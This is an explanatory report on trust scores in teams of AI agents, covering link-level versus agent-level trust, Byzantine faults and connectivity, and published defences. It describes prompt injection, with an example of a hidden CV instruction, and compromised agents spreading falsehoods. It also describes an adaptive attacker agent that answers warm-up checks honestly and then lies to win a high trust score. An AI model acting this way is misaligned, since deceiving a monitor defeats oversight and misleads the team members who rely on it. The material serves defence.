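# Trust in links and trust in agents in multi-agent systems

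## Agents, links and the purpose of a trust score

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, robots or language models, called agents, that work on a shared task and send one another messages. Each agent acts on the messages it receives and sends its own. An agent that relies on another agent's output takes on that agent's mistakes, and if an attacker controls the other agent, the harm spreads through its output. A trust model is the part of the system that limits these effects. It turns evidence about past behaviour into a number or a verdict that sets how far one agent relies on another.

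The idea is older than language-model agents. Online marketplaces needed something like it once strangers began to trade, and a formula that Jøsang and Ismail (2002) developed for e-commerce in *The Beta Reputation System* is now used in defences for teams of language models. Six national cyber agencies warn in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an attacker who takes over one agent can also harm every agent that trusts it completely.

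### A team drawn as a graph

The usual picture of a multi-agent system is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point (or node) is an agent, and each arrow is a link that carries messages one way, from a sender to a receiver. Two agents that talk in both directions therefore have two links between them. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a defence for language-model teams, uses this picture and describes each node as having an underlying model, a role, a memory, and outside tools such as a search engine. The team works in rounds. In each round, an agent's model receives the original task and the replies that came in along the agent's links, and produces a new reply.

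The rest of this report uses a small software team as its example. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) mentions planners, coders and reviewers as a typical division of labour; the example team adds a researcher and a deployer.

| Agent | Job | Sends to |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | splits the request into tasks | Researcher, Coder |
| Researcher | looks up documentation and packages | Coder, Reviewer |
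| Coder | writes the program | Reviewer, Deployer |
| Reviewer | checks the code | Deployer, Planner |
| Deployer | puts the program into live use | nobody in the team |

That makes eight links out of a possible twenty. Researcher has no link to Deployer, but a false statement from Researcher can still reach Deployer through Coder, Reviewer, or both. If it arrives through both, Deployer receives the same falsehood from two senders, which looks like independent confirmation. Reviewer also links back to Planner, so an error can return to Planner and shape the next round of tasks.

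### What travels along a link

A thermostat or a drone may send a single number as a message. Language-model agents mostly exchange text: a plan, a summary of a web page, a block of code, a request to do something. In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent, a public protocol for agents from different builders. Its messages consist of parts, each of which is text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The protocol also treats the sender as opaque, so the receiver cannot see the sender's model, memory, tools or internal plan and has to judge it by its output.

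Text, unlike a temperature reading, can be used for prompt injection, an attack in which someone places an instruction inside material that a language model should treat only as data. For example, hidden text in a CV can tell a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. The attack works because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says engineers may never fully remove this weakness.

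A message from Researcher to Coder can do harm either by stating something untrue or by carrying an order that Coder's model then follows. The models also apply little caution by default. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness of these teams to agents that treat all incoming messages equally, whatever their quality.

### What a trust score is for

Coder could avoid the problem by relying on nobody, but then it would have to repeat Researcher's work, and there would be little point in having a team. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) calls this tension a paradox because more trust between agents raises their task success rate but also steadily increases how much they expose to one another. A trust score lets the system allow partial reliance and adjust it as evidence comes in. The score can apply to a single link or to an agent as a whole.

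The mildest use of a score is to weight a message. If Coder and Researcher disagree about which package to use, Coder can use Researcher's score to decide how much Researcher's answer should influence its own. Abedini and colleagues describe this process with the Friedkin–Johnsen model from the social sciences, in which an agent's next answer is a weighted average of its starting answer, its current answer and its neighbours' answers. They found that it closely matches how teams of language models reach agreement. It can also be used to calculate how far a single attacker that never changes its answer can shift the group's answers.

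Take *N* agents that all talk to each other. Let *w* be the weight each sound agent gives the attacker among its peers, and ψ the share of a sound agent's final answer that comes from its peers and not from its own starting answer. The attacker's share of the group's average answer is then

1/*N* + *w*(*N* − 1)ψ / (*N*(1 − ψ(1 − *w*))).

With five agents, ψ = 0.5 and equal weights of 0.25, the attacker's share is 36%. Cutting its weight to 0.05 lowers the share to about 24%. The attacker's own answer, counted as one of five, accounts for 20 percentage points of that, so cutting the weight further could lower the share by only about 4 more points.

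But if ψ = 1, meaning that agents have no attachment to their starting answers, the share is 100% for any weight above zero. Abedini and colleagues prove that the same is true of connected networks in general. One completely stubborn agent eventually wins over all the agreeable ones, and a low weight only makes it take longer. Low weights therefore protect a team only if its members keep some judgement of their own.

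For that reason, a system can also use a score to take stronger action. It can raise an alarm, so that a person or another agent checks the message before anyone acts on it. It can cut a single link, such as the one from Researcher to Coder, and leave Researcher's link to Reviewer in place. Or it can remove the agent altogether. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a defence tested on teams that write code, removes an agent when its score drops below a threshold such as 0.3. It starts a replica with the same role but without the suspect memory, connects it to the old agent's neighbours, and then deletes every link into and out of the original. Removing the agent without replacing it would be simpler, but a team that loses its only Coder stops working, which may be what the attacker wanted. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* instead ties the score to permissions, so an agent whose score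 falls stays in the team but is allowed to do less.

### Detection, response and the two kinds of error

Detection means working out that something is wrong, and response means doing something about it. Either can happen without the other. An alarm that nobody acts on is detection without response. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023), a survey about robots and other physical systems, defines security as the ability to detect or prevent an attack and resilience as the ability to overcome one once it occurs. It notes that a system can sometimes be resilient to an attacking agent without ever identifying it. For instance, a robot that takes the median of five temperature readings limits the effect of one wild value without identifying who sent it.

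Weighting can work this way without a verdict on any agent, but cutting a link or removing an agent requires one. The detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a good message or a sound agent as bad, or it can miss a bad one. Most detectors compare a score with a threshold, so moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other.

He and colleagues make the trade-off explicit. Their detector flags a message when its estimated probability of being untrustworthy passes a threshold. They choose the threshold that maximises the rate of bad messages caught plus the rate of good messages accepted, minus the rates of false alarms and misses. The four rates come in pairs that add up to one, so the sum reduces to twice the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. This rule doesn't account for how rare bad messages are, which matters a lot in practice.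 Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad messages and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and a team exchanges 1,000 messages, of which 10 are bad. The detector will flag 9 bad messages and about 50 good ones, so around 85% of its alarms will be false.

Whether this is tolerable depends on the response to each alarm. If Coder just looks something up again, fifty false alarms are a nuisance. If each alarm removes an agent, the defence will disable the team faster than most attackers could. Li and colleagues criticise earlier defences on these grounds, because they block an agent permanently after one suspicious act even though language models sometimes produce nonsense without an attacker. The consequences of an error also depend on where in the graph it occurs. A miss at Deployer can put malicious code into live use, while Reviewer may still catch a miss at Researcher.

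Published error rates need careful reading. Li and colleagues count false alarms per harmless task, which may involve many messages, while He and colleagues count them per good message, so the two figures are not comparable.

### The simplest score

Most of the scores in this field grow out of a count. Keep a tally of good and bad outcomes, and compute

trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

If Coder has checked eight reports from Researcher and found seven right and one wrong, the score is (7 + 1) / (7 + 1 + 2) = 0.8. Before Coder has checked any, the score is 1/2, a neutral starting point.

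The extra 1 and 2 come from probability theory. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011), which uses the same method, treats trust as the probability that an agent will perform a particular, expected action. That probability is unknown, so the method represents it with a beta distribution, a curve over all values from 0 to 1. Before any evidence the curve is flat, which is equivalent to counting one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. This adds 1 to the number of good outcomes and 2 to the total. Each real outcome reshapes the curve, and the score is the mean of the distribution. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the formula in the same form, for one party A's trust in another party B.

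The score alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with no record scores 0.5, and so does an agent with fifty good outcomes and fifty bad, but the standard deviation of the curve is about 0.29 for the first agent and about 0.05 for the second. A system that stores only the score can't distinguish a newcomer from an agent with a long record of good outcomes half the time, which is a reason to store the counts of good and bad outcomes.

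Old evidence can also mislead, since an agent that was reliable last month may not be reliable today. Jøsang and Ismail multiply past counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a good outcome from ten reports ago counts about 35% as much as a new one. This helps when an agent's behavior changes over time, but it helps less against an adversary who builds up a good record on purpose. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two had good ratings, which they earned by rating each other and by making honest sales first.

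Li and colleagues deal with the patient adversary by counting bad outcomes much more heavily than good ones. Researcher has a score of 0.8, based on seven good reports and one bad. Under the plain formula, it takes seventeen more bad reports in a row to push the score below 0.3. If each new bad report counts ten times, it takes only two, because the score falls to 8/20, or 0.4, and then to 8/30, or 0.27. Two honest mistakes would lower the score just as much. A heavier penalty therefore reduces misses but increases false alarms, and no choice of penalty avoids this tradeoff.

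All of this assumes that somebody can tell a good outcome from a bad one and knows which tally to change. Suppose Researcher tells Coder that a small open-source package for handling dates is safe, Coder builds it in, and the package turns out to contain malicious code. Someone may have altered the message in transit, in which case Researcher is sound and its reports to Reviewer may be fine. An attacker may control Researcher, in which case Reviewer needs to know too. Or Researcher may have unknowingly repeated false information from a doctored web page.

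The last possibility occurred in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, where agents that no attacker controlled took up an attacker's falsehoods and went on spreading them. Coder has little evidence for telling these cases apart. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) observes that agents further down a chain cannot independently check where an analysis came from, and gives the example of a payment agent that makes unauthorised transactions because it accepted a compromised analyst's findings. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners likewise warn that when several agents contribute to a wrong result, it is hard to determine which component caused it. Coder has one false message, which arrived on one link from one sender, and must decide whether the mark should go against the link, Researcher or the message.

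## Link-level and agent-level trust defined

Coder's decision depends partly on how the team stores trust. If the system keeps one number for Researcher, Coder's bad experience also changes how Reviewer treats Researcher. If it keeps a separate number for each link, Coder can rely less on Researcher without changing how Reviewer treats Researcher. A single number wrongly penalizes Researcher if someone altered the message in transit, while separate numbers leave Reviewer exposed if an attacker controls Researcher.

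### A matrix and a vector

Link-level trust gives every link its own value. The value w(*i*,*j*) measures how much receiver *i* relies on what it receives from sender *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1. These values form a matrix with one row for each receiver and one column for each sender. Agent-level trust gives each agent *j* a single value, t(*j*), which all receivers use, so the values form a vector. If *n* agents all talk to one another, link-level trust needs *n*(*n* − 1) values and agent-level trust needs *n*, or 9,900 and 100 for a hundred agents.

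The matrix reduces to the vector exactly when, for each sender *j*, every receiver *i* gives it the same value, so that w(*i*,*j*) = t(*j*). For example, if both of Researcher's receivers give it 0.8, that one number can replace its column, but if one gives it 0.8 and the other 0.7, no single number can.

Here are both for the example team. The link values come from the counting formula, and the bottom row averages each column.

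| Receiver | Planner as sender | Researcher as sender | Coder as sender | Reviewer as sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | – | 0.9 |
| Researcher | 0.9 | – | – | – |
| Coder | 0.9 | 0.8 | – | – |
| Reviewer | – | 0.4 | 0.7 | – |
| Deployer | – | – | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| One score for the sender | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Coder has found seven of Researcher's reports right and one wrong. Reviewer has found three right and five wrong. Deployer has never checked anything from Coder, so that entry is the neutral 0.5. Deployer has no column because it sends nothing, but a system could still give it an agent-level score from other evidence, such as a log of failed releases.

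The bottom row loses no information about Planner and Reviewer. Researcher and Coder both score 0.6, Researcher because two receivers disagree about it and Coder because one receiver, Deployer, has no record of it yet. Pooling the counts instead of averaging the scores would give Researcher 0.61, and it would give Coder 0.7 because Deployer's empty record adds nothing. Neither method preserves the disagreement about Researcher. With a cut-off of 0.5, the team would keep accepting Researcher's reports on every link, including the one where most of them have been wrong.

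Many models rescale each receiver's weights to add up to 1, which can make an agent-level score look like a link-level one. Suppose every receiver uses the scores in the bottom row. Coder hears from Planner (0.9) and Researcher (0.6), so its rescaled weight for Researcher is 0.40. Reviewer hears from Researcher and Coder (0.6 each), so its rescaled weight for Researcher is 0.50. These weights differ even though both receivers trust Researcher equally, so comparing weights down a column only makes sense before rescaling.

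The order of the indices also matters. *The Trust Fabric* (Balija, Singal and colleagues, 2025) proposes an open web of agents in which a weight on each connection stands for one agent's trust in another. The paper describes an agent's score as the average of the incoming weights, but its formula averages the outgoing weights, so the score would measure how much the agent trusts others, not how much others trust it.

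### Why receivers disagree about one sender

Coder's 0.8 and Reviewer's 0.4 could differ simply because the two have seen different evidence. Each has checked only eight reports, so luck matters. If Researcher were equally reliable towards both, a split at least as uneven as seven good reports against three would still turn up about 12% of the time. (That figure comes from Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways of dealing ten good and six bad reports into two piles of eight.)

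Researcher may also treat Coder and Reviewer differently. An attacker who controls Researcher could send accurate reports to Coder to keep its trust, and false ones to Reviewer. Or Researcher may send equally good reports to both, but someone may be altering them on the link to Reviewer. Finally, the two receivers may need different information. Coder mostly asks which function to call, while Reviewer asks about known security holes. If Researcher's security sources are two years old, it will be less useful to Reviewer even though it is equally honest with both.

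Only unequal treatment and a bad channel suggest an attack, and neither proves one. Planner may have told Researcher to keep Reviewer's summaries short, and a faulty connection can cut off the end of a message even if no one has tampered with it.

Coder and Reviewer can narrow the possibilities by checking the same reports against the same standard. If the gap in their trust closes, luck or different needs probably explained it. If it doesn't, they can compare the texts they received. If they received different versions of the same report, either Researcher wrote both or someone changed one in transit, and even a precise trust score can't distinguish between these two cases.

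### Judging a single message

Link-level and agent-level scores both depend on a record, so they are of little use for judging the first message from a new sender. Message-level trust is a judgement of a single message, made before consulting the history of the link or the sender. When Researcher recommends a package for handling dates, Coder can check whether the package exists and scan its code, and the result doesn't depend on who recommended it. The detector of He and colleagues works at this level, using the receiving model's attention patterns to score each message.

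Link-level and agent-level trust are both built from judgements of single messages. A link's tally adds up the good and bad outcomes for one sender and one receiver, and an agent's tally adds them up over all its links. These totals can't be broken back down into their parts. For example, nobody can tell from a total of ten good reports and six bad ones that five of the bad ones went to Reviewer. But judging messages one at a time can miss bias. If Researcher always recommends packages from the same supplier, each recommendation may pass every check, and the bias shows only in the record of its recommendations.

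### Trust between a truster, a trustee and a task

Early computational work on trust is closer to the matrix than to the vector. In 1994 the computer scientist Stephen Marsh set out a model with three kinds of trust, each on a scale from −1 (complete distrust) to just under +1. He left out +1 because he thought blind trust, which involves no weighing of evidence, isn't trust. In eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*, Marsh later described the model as the first that tried to bring the computational and the social together.

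Basic trust is an agent's general readiness to trust, based on all its past experience and not directed at any particular agent. General trust is one agent's trust in another, which corresponds to w(*i*,*j*). Situational trust is one agent's trust in another for a particular purpose. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. None of the three is a score that all agents share.

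Marsh calculates situational trust by multiplying three numbers: the utility of the situation to the truster, its importance, and the truster's estimate of general trust. The truster cooperates if the result is above a threshold, which is

importance × perceived risk / (perceived competence + general trust).

Suppose Coder's general trust in Researcher is 0.8, and Coder wants documentation from Researcher, with a utility of 0.9 and an importance of 0.5. Situational trust is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. If the perceived risk is 0.6 and Researcher's perceived competence is 0.7, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.2, so Coder goes ahead because its situational trust is higher. Now suppose Coder wants Researcher to rewrite a live database, with the same utility and importance but a risk of 0.95 and a competence of only 0.2. The threshold rises to 0.475 and Coder refuses, although its general trust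 in Researcher hasn't changed.

In Marsh's formulas, importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so any value above zero cancels out and doesn't affect the decision. Multiplying two negative numbers also gives a positive one, so a harmful situation with a distrusted partner can score as highly as a good situation with a trusted one, a problem Marsh pointed out.

His treatment of memory is more useful here. An optimist sets its trust in a partner to the highest value from their past dealings, a pessimist to the lowest, and a realist to the average. With past values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the optimist's trust would be 0.7, the pessimist's 0.2 and the realist's 0.5. Two receivers can therefore disagree about how much to trust a sender even with the same evidence.

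Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that trust consists of beliefs about a particular person, including what that person can do and is willing to do, and that the probability follows from these beliefs. They were answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought that in commerce the word "trust" added nothing to a calculation of risk. They agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability. In their example, a father worried about a boy who is accompanying his daughter asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not for the probability of an assault.

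This matters for a team of agents because the same low score can call for different remedies. A better search tool will fix Researcher's errors if they come from a poor tool, but it may make matters worse if an attacker has changed Researcher's instructions.

In a 2009 paper for the *Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies* at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, Falcone and Castelfranchi turned the idea into a formula. A truster's degree of trust in a trustee for a given task equals the trustee's ability multiplied by its willingness, both as the truster judges them. If Coder puts Researcher's ability and willingness at 0.9 each, its trust is 0.81. If Reviewer agrees about the ability but puts the willingness at 0.45, its trust is about 0.41. These values are close to those in the table, but the formula also shows that the two agents disagree only about Researcher's willingness.

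Falcone and Castelfranchi then add up the trust that all the trusters place in one agent and call the total its trust capital. This gives one number per agent, which suits their purpose of working out the agent's bargaining power. It would be a poor guide to whose code to run, because it doesn't measure reliability. Ten partners who each trust an agent at 0.3 give it a capital of 3.0, while two who each trust it at 0.9 give it only 1.8.

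Philosophers have also described trust as a three-place relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* gives Annette Baier's 1986 version, "A trusts B with valued item C". It also notes Karen Jones's objection that such accounts leave out a more basic kind of trust, which terror often undermines. Marsh's basic trust, which needs no particular partner or task, could include something like it.

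### Is trustworthiness a property of the agent?

The vector still has a natural argument in its favor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on trust distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. On this view, the matrix records several agents' attitudes, but the team wants to know trustworthiness. Coder's 0.8 and Reviewer's 0.4 are then two imperfect measurements of the same quantity, and combining them should give a better estimate than either alone.

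The argument works for competence but less well for honesty. Robert Demolombe's paper at the same AAMAS workshop defines the two in a way that shows the difference. Agent *i* trusts agent *j*'s competence about a statement if *i* believes that whenever *j* believes the statement, it is true. This belief concerns only *j* and the world. Agent *i* trusts *j*'s sincerity if *i* believes that whenever *j* tells *i* the statement, *j* believes it. This belief also concerns the receiver, *i*. If Researcher is sincere towards Coder but insincere towards Reviewer, averaging their scores for it gives a number that is wrong for both.

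Some philosophers define trustworthiness partly by the trustee's relation to whoever is trusting it. *Whom Do We Trust?* defines it by competence, predictability and responsiveness, and denies that these are fixed characteristics of the trustee. Responsiveness here means the trustee's willingness towards the particular person who trusts it.

"Honest with Coder, dishonest with Reviewer" is still a property of Researcher, but recording it takes one entry for each receiver, which recreates the matrix. The property view also doesn't account for tampered links. Reviewer would be wrong to rely on a tampered message even if Researcher were perfectly trustworthy. A single t(*j*) is therefore safest when the question is about competence at a given task, the sender treats all receivers alike, and the links are sound.

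Demolombe also grades how regularly the trustee is right separately from how strongly the truster believes in that regularity, much as stored counts show how much evidence supports a score. A receiver with little evidence of its own about a sender has good reason to use other receivers' evidence, if it has grounds to think the sender treats all receivers alike.

### Global and local scores on Epinions

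Epinions, a product review website, let users declare that they trusted or distrusted other users, and its data show how often people disagree about whom to trust. Massa and Avesani (2005), in *Controversial Users Demand Local Trust Metrics*, studied about 132,000 users who had made 717,667 statements of trust and 123,705 of distrust. Of the 84,601 users who had received at least one statement, 17,090, or about 20%, had received at least one of each kind. Massa and Avesani were most interested in controversial users, whom many people trust and many distrust. Only 1,247 users had received at least ten statements of each kind.

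Massa and Avesani hid one statement at a time and tried to predict it from the rest. A global metric gives each user one score for everybody, as t(*j*) does. EigenTrust, a well-known method for file-sharing networks, is a global metric. A local metric makes a separate prediction for each judging user. Theirs starts from that user, follows statements of trust outward for a few steps, and gives more weight to the opinions of people the user has reason to trust. The local metric did better on controversial users. If ten people trust a user and ten distrust the same user, any global score is bound to be wrong for ten of them.

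Local scores also have drawbacks. They cannot be computed when no chain of trust connects the two users, whereas a global score is available for anyone with a record. In *Trust Metrics on Controversial Users* (2007), Massa and Avesani also warn that global metrics could lead a society toward a tyranny of the majority, and local ones toward echo chambers, in which people hear only from those who already agree with them.

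The study applies only partly to teams of agents. Much of the disagreement on Epinions was probably about taste, whereas whether a package contains malicious code is a matter of fact. The study is good evidence that one score per agent can be a poor fit simply because agents have different needs, but much weaker evidence that local scores are better at finding attackers. Local scores can also create echo chambers, which are a serious weakness in a security system. If Reviewer discovers that Researcher is compromised and only Reviewer's own score for Researcher changes, Coder will keep using Researcher's packages.

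### A matrix with the contents of a vector

The defence that Abedini and colleagues tested in March 2026 shows that a matrix doesn't guarantee link-level trust. Their opinion model, the weighted average of starting, current and neighbours' answers, has a weight for every link. With each belief written as a set of probabilities over the possible answers, the update in each round is

*b*ᵢ(next) = γᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢ*b*ᵢ + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ].

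Here *s*ᵢ is the agent's starting belief, *b*ᵢ its current belief, γᵢ its attachment to the starting belief, and αᵢ its resistance to changing its current one. The sum is the average belief of its neighbours, weighted by trust, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Suppose Coder started out 90% sure of an answer and still is, while its neighbours average 30%. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, its next belief is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (0.45 + 0.15) = 66%.

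The language models discuss a question in ordinary text and report their probabilities each round. They don't calculate the equation themselves; the researchers fit it to the reports afterward. Across six models and two sets of questions, the equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation over ten rounds. When the researchers fitted it only up to round seven, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. These results strongly support the averaging, but they give less support for a separate weight on each link, because for fully connected teams the researchers gave each sender one weight for all its listeners.

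The defence takes its weights from a trust matrix kept by a central owner, who knows the right answers to some questions. The agents cannot see or change this matrix. In the warm-up version, each agent first answers ten test questions on its own, and the owner squares its accuracy to set its weight. An agent that gets 80% right receives 0.8² = 0.64 from every listener. Each entry's label includes a listener, but the calculation does not use it, so all the values in a column are the same. This is agent-level trust by the definition above, and Abedini and colleagues likewise call trust a property of the speaker.

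In the sparse version, every entry starts at 0.5, and the owner updates trust on a random 20% of the real questions, again based on whether the speaker's first answer was right. A combined version starts with the warm-up and continues with the sparse updates. The owner changes an entry only if the two agents are linked, but all of a speaker's listeners start from the same value and receive the same correction, so these versions are agent-level too.

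The owner places the score beside the speaker's name in each listener's prompt and tells the listener to follow the most trusted peers. Listeners may follow that instruction closely or loosely, so the speaker's influence can vary from link to link even though its score is the same for every listener.

Abedini and colleagues measured the attack success rate as the share of sound agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. They counted only questions that the whole team got right without an attacker. The static attacker defends a wrong answer from the start, while the adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and then lies.

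| Model | Static, no defence | Static, sparse | Static, warm-up | Adaptive, warm-up | Adaptive, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Against the static attacker, the warm-up helped every model, and the sparse version helped all but MiniMax-M2.5. Against the adaptive attacker, the warm-up alone was worse than no defence, probably because of the scoring rule. An attacker with a perfect warm-up has a trust score of 1, an honest agent with 80% accuracy has 0.64, and the prompt instructs agents to prefer the higher score. The combined version undid much of this harm, but for three of the five models, the adaptive attack still succeeded more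 often than the static attack did with no defence.

The attacker's position also limits what any weight can do. With no trust defence, an attacker at the centre of a star-shaped team, where the other agents talk only to the central one, succeeded 65% of the time on average. Attackers succeeded 33% of the time in fully connected teams and 24% of the time at the edge of a star. The opinion model explains the centre's advantage. An agent's weights must add up to 1, so an agent with only one sender must give that sender a weight of 1, however low its trust score. In the example team, this applies to Planner, which hears only from Reviewer, and Researcher, which hears only from Planner.

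The owner scores each speaker's first answer, so the defence also doesn't account for what later reaches each listener. Researcher could give a correct first answer and then argue for a wrong one without lowering its score. If someone altered only the messages on the link from Researcher to Reviewer, Researcher's answers would still be right, and Reviewer would still see 0.64 beside every forged message.

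## Compromised agents and compromised links

The forged messages Reviewer received come from a bad link between two uncompromised agents. Reviewer might see the same text if an attacker controlled Researcher itself. Research in distributed computing, the study of how separate machines carry out a task together, has covered both kinds of fault for over forty years, and its results show what a team needs to keep working despite each.

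The worst-case model goes back to "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals try to agree on a battle plan while traitors among them send false messages. A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including deliberately act against the system.

### What a bad agent and a bad link can do

A Byzantine agent may send false messages, send nothing, or send different messages to receivers that should get the same one. *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (Tseng and Vaidya, 2012) also assumes that Byzantine agents can work together and know everything about the system, including the content of every message. Few real attackers know that much, but a defence that works against such an attacker also works against weaker ones.

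On a Byzantine link, the receiver doesn't always get what the sender sent, even though both agents may be sound. In *Agreement in synchronous networks with ubiquitous faults*, Santoro and Widmayer (2007) distinguish three ways this can happen: a message can disappear, its content can change, or a message can arrive that nobody sent. A link can also be faulty in only one direction, for instance when a radio's transmitter breaks but its receiver still works.

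Links between language model agents can be compromised even when the agents encrypt their traffic. *MIRROR* (2026) describes agents that communicate through outside gateways. The encryption ends at the gateway, so whoever runs it can read and change the text.

A bad agent can corrupt all its outgoing links at once, while a bad link corrupts only one. A bad agent can also change or hold back any message that others route through it.

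Compromising one link can still do serious harm. *MESA* (2026) ranks the links of a language-model team by how urgently they need protection. It separates a link's criticality (how much damage hostile content would do there) from its exposure (whether a given attacker can get hostile content onto it). Deployer's incoming links are probably the most critical in the example team, but Researcher's may be more exposed because Researcher reads the open web.

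### Bad links that change from round to round

If the same link is bad throughout, the team can find it and stop using it. Santoro and Widmayer study transient faults, where a different set of links can be bad in each round. This could happen on an unreliable network, or at a gateway where an attacker picks a new message to alter each time. Finding a bad link then doesn't help, because the next fault may be somewhere else.

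Two bad links whose location can change each round can do more harm than one bad agent that corrupts all four of its outgoing links. In a four-dimensional hypercube of 16 agents, where each agent has four neighbours, the other 15 can still agree on a yes-or-no question despite one such agent. But Santoro and Widmayer prove that if an attacker can corrupt a new pair of links every round, no method can guarantee agreement among even nine of the 16, because the attacker can always pick a pair that keeps the outcome undecided.

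The kind of fault matters as well as the number. If bad links can change the content of messages but never lose or invent any, the agents can agree however many links are bad. Suppose they need to know whether any of them has found a security hole. An agent that has found one sends a message to its neighbours, and any agent that receives a message sends one to its own neighbours. If no agent has found a hole, they all stay silent. The agents only need to notice whether a message arrives, so an attacker can't mislead them by changing the text.

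### How many independent paths a team needs

Consensus is the standard test of whether a team can survive faults. Every sound agent must eventually settle on an answer, all of them must settle on the same one, and it must be an answer that some sound agent started with.

Whether this is possible depends on how well connected the network is. Node-connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network, and edge-connectivity is the smallest number of two-way links whose removal would do so. *Recent Results on Fault-Tolerant Consensus in Message-Passing Networks* (Tseng, 2016) compares the results for the two kinds of fault. These results apply to networks where all links are two-way, messages arrive on time and agents don't sign their messages.

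| Faults | Connectivity needed | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| *f* bad agents | node-connectivity of 2*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 |
| *f* bad links | edge-connectivity of 2*f* + 1 | 2*f* + 2 |

The last entry follows from the connectivity, since an agent needs 2*f* + 1 neighbours to have that many links. Santoro and Widmayer prove that an edge-connectivity of 2*f* + 1 is always enough when the bad links move. They prove that it is also necessary in networks whose edge-connectivity equals the largest number of neighbours any agent has, such as those where every agent is linked to every other.

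The reason for 2*f* + 1 is that a message can travel by several paths. By Menger's theorem, if the node-connectivity is three, any two agents without a direct link have at least three paths between them that share no intermediate agent. One compromised agent can interfere with only one of these paths, so the receiver can accept the version that arrives on the other two. Edge-connectivity works the same way, except that the paths share no link.

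Two paths aren't enough to tolerate one fault, because if one delivers "safe" and the other "malicious", the receiver can't tell which to believe. Tseng and Vaidya (2014), in *Iterative Approximate Consensus in the presence of Byzantine Link Failures*, base an impossibility proof on this problem. An agent that can't tell which of its links are bad has to choose a value that would be acceptable whichever ones they are. In a poorly connected network, this can force it to keep its current value, so two groups that start with different values never converge.

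A team also needs a minimum size to tolerate bad agents, because those agents can lie about what others told them. Suppose Planner sends an order to two agents, and each tells the other what it heard. If one hears "deploy" and the other reports hearing "wait", either Planner or the other agent could be lying. With a third receiver, each receiver has three versions of the order and can follow the majority. If one receiver is bad, the other two each have two true versions, which form the majority. If Planner is bad and sends a different order to each receiver, all three compare the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

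Hadzilacos's *Connectivity requirements for Byzantine Agreement under restricted types of failures* covers agent and link faults together using a connectivity pair, which counts the agents and links that an attacker would have to remove in combination to disconnect the network. The pair must exceed (2*t*, 2*k*) for the network to survive *t* Byzantine agents and *k* Byzantine links.

One-way links complicate this. Tseng and Vaidya's 2014 paper gives an example of four fully linked agents and a fifth that only listens to three of them. No agent hears from the fifth, so connectivity is below three, but the team can still survive one bad link because the fifth agent has no influence on the others. Tseng and Vaidya showed in 2012 that surviving a single bad agent in a network with one-way links still requires every agent to hear from at least three others.

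Meeting these thresholds means that some method works, but agents left to themselves may not use it. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents ran on a language model with 3 billion parameters, far weaker than the models now used for serious agent work. With two bad agents added, the group agreed in 0% to 80% of trials, depending on the settings, even though it was much larger than the seven agents that theory requires. It sometimes failed to agree even with no bad agents.

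The researchers then filtered out the two highest and two lowest numbers before each honest agent saw the rest. With this filter, the team agreed every time. The test was fairly easy for the filter because the bad agents had instructions to push towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who stayed within the range of the honest agents' numbers could get past it.

### Two groups that share one member

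The two kinds of connectivity can differ widely. Suppose a research group consists of Hub, R1, R2 and R3, and a coding group consists of Hub, C1, C2 and C3, with two-way links between all members of the same group. Only Hub belongs to both groups, so there are seven agents in all.

An attacker removing links can split this network only by splitting one of the groups. That takes at least three two-way links, so the edge-connectivity is 3. An attacker removing agents only has to remove Hub, so the node-connectivity is 1. The team can survive one compromised link, but it can't guarantee surviving one compromised agent.

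R1 can reach C1 by three paths that share no link:

- R1 → Hub → C1
- R1 → R2 → Hub → C2 → C1
- R1 → R3 → Hub → C3 → C1

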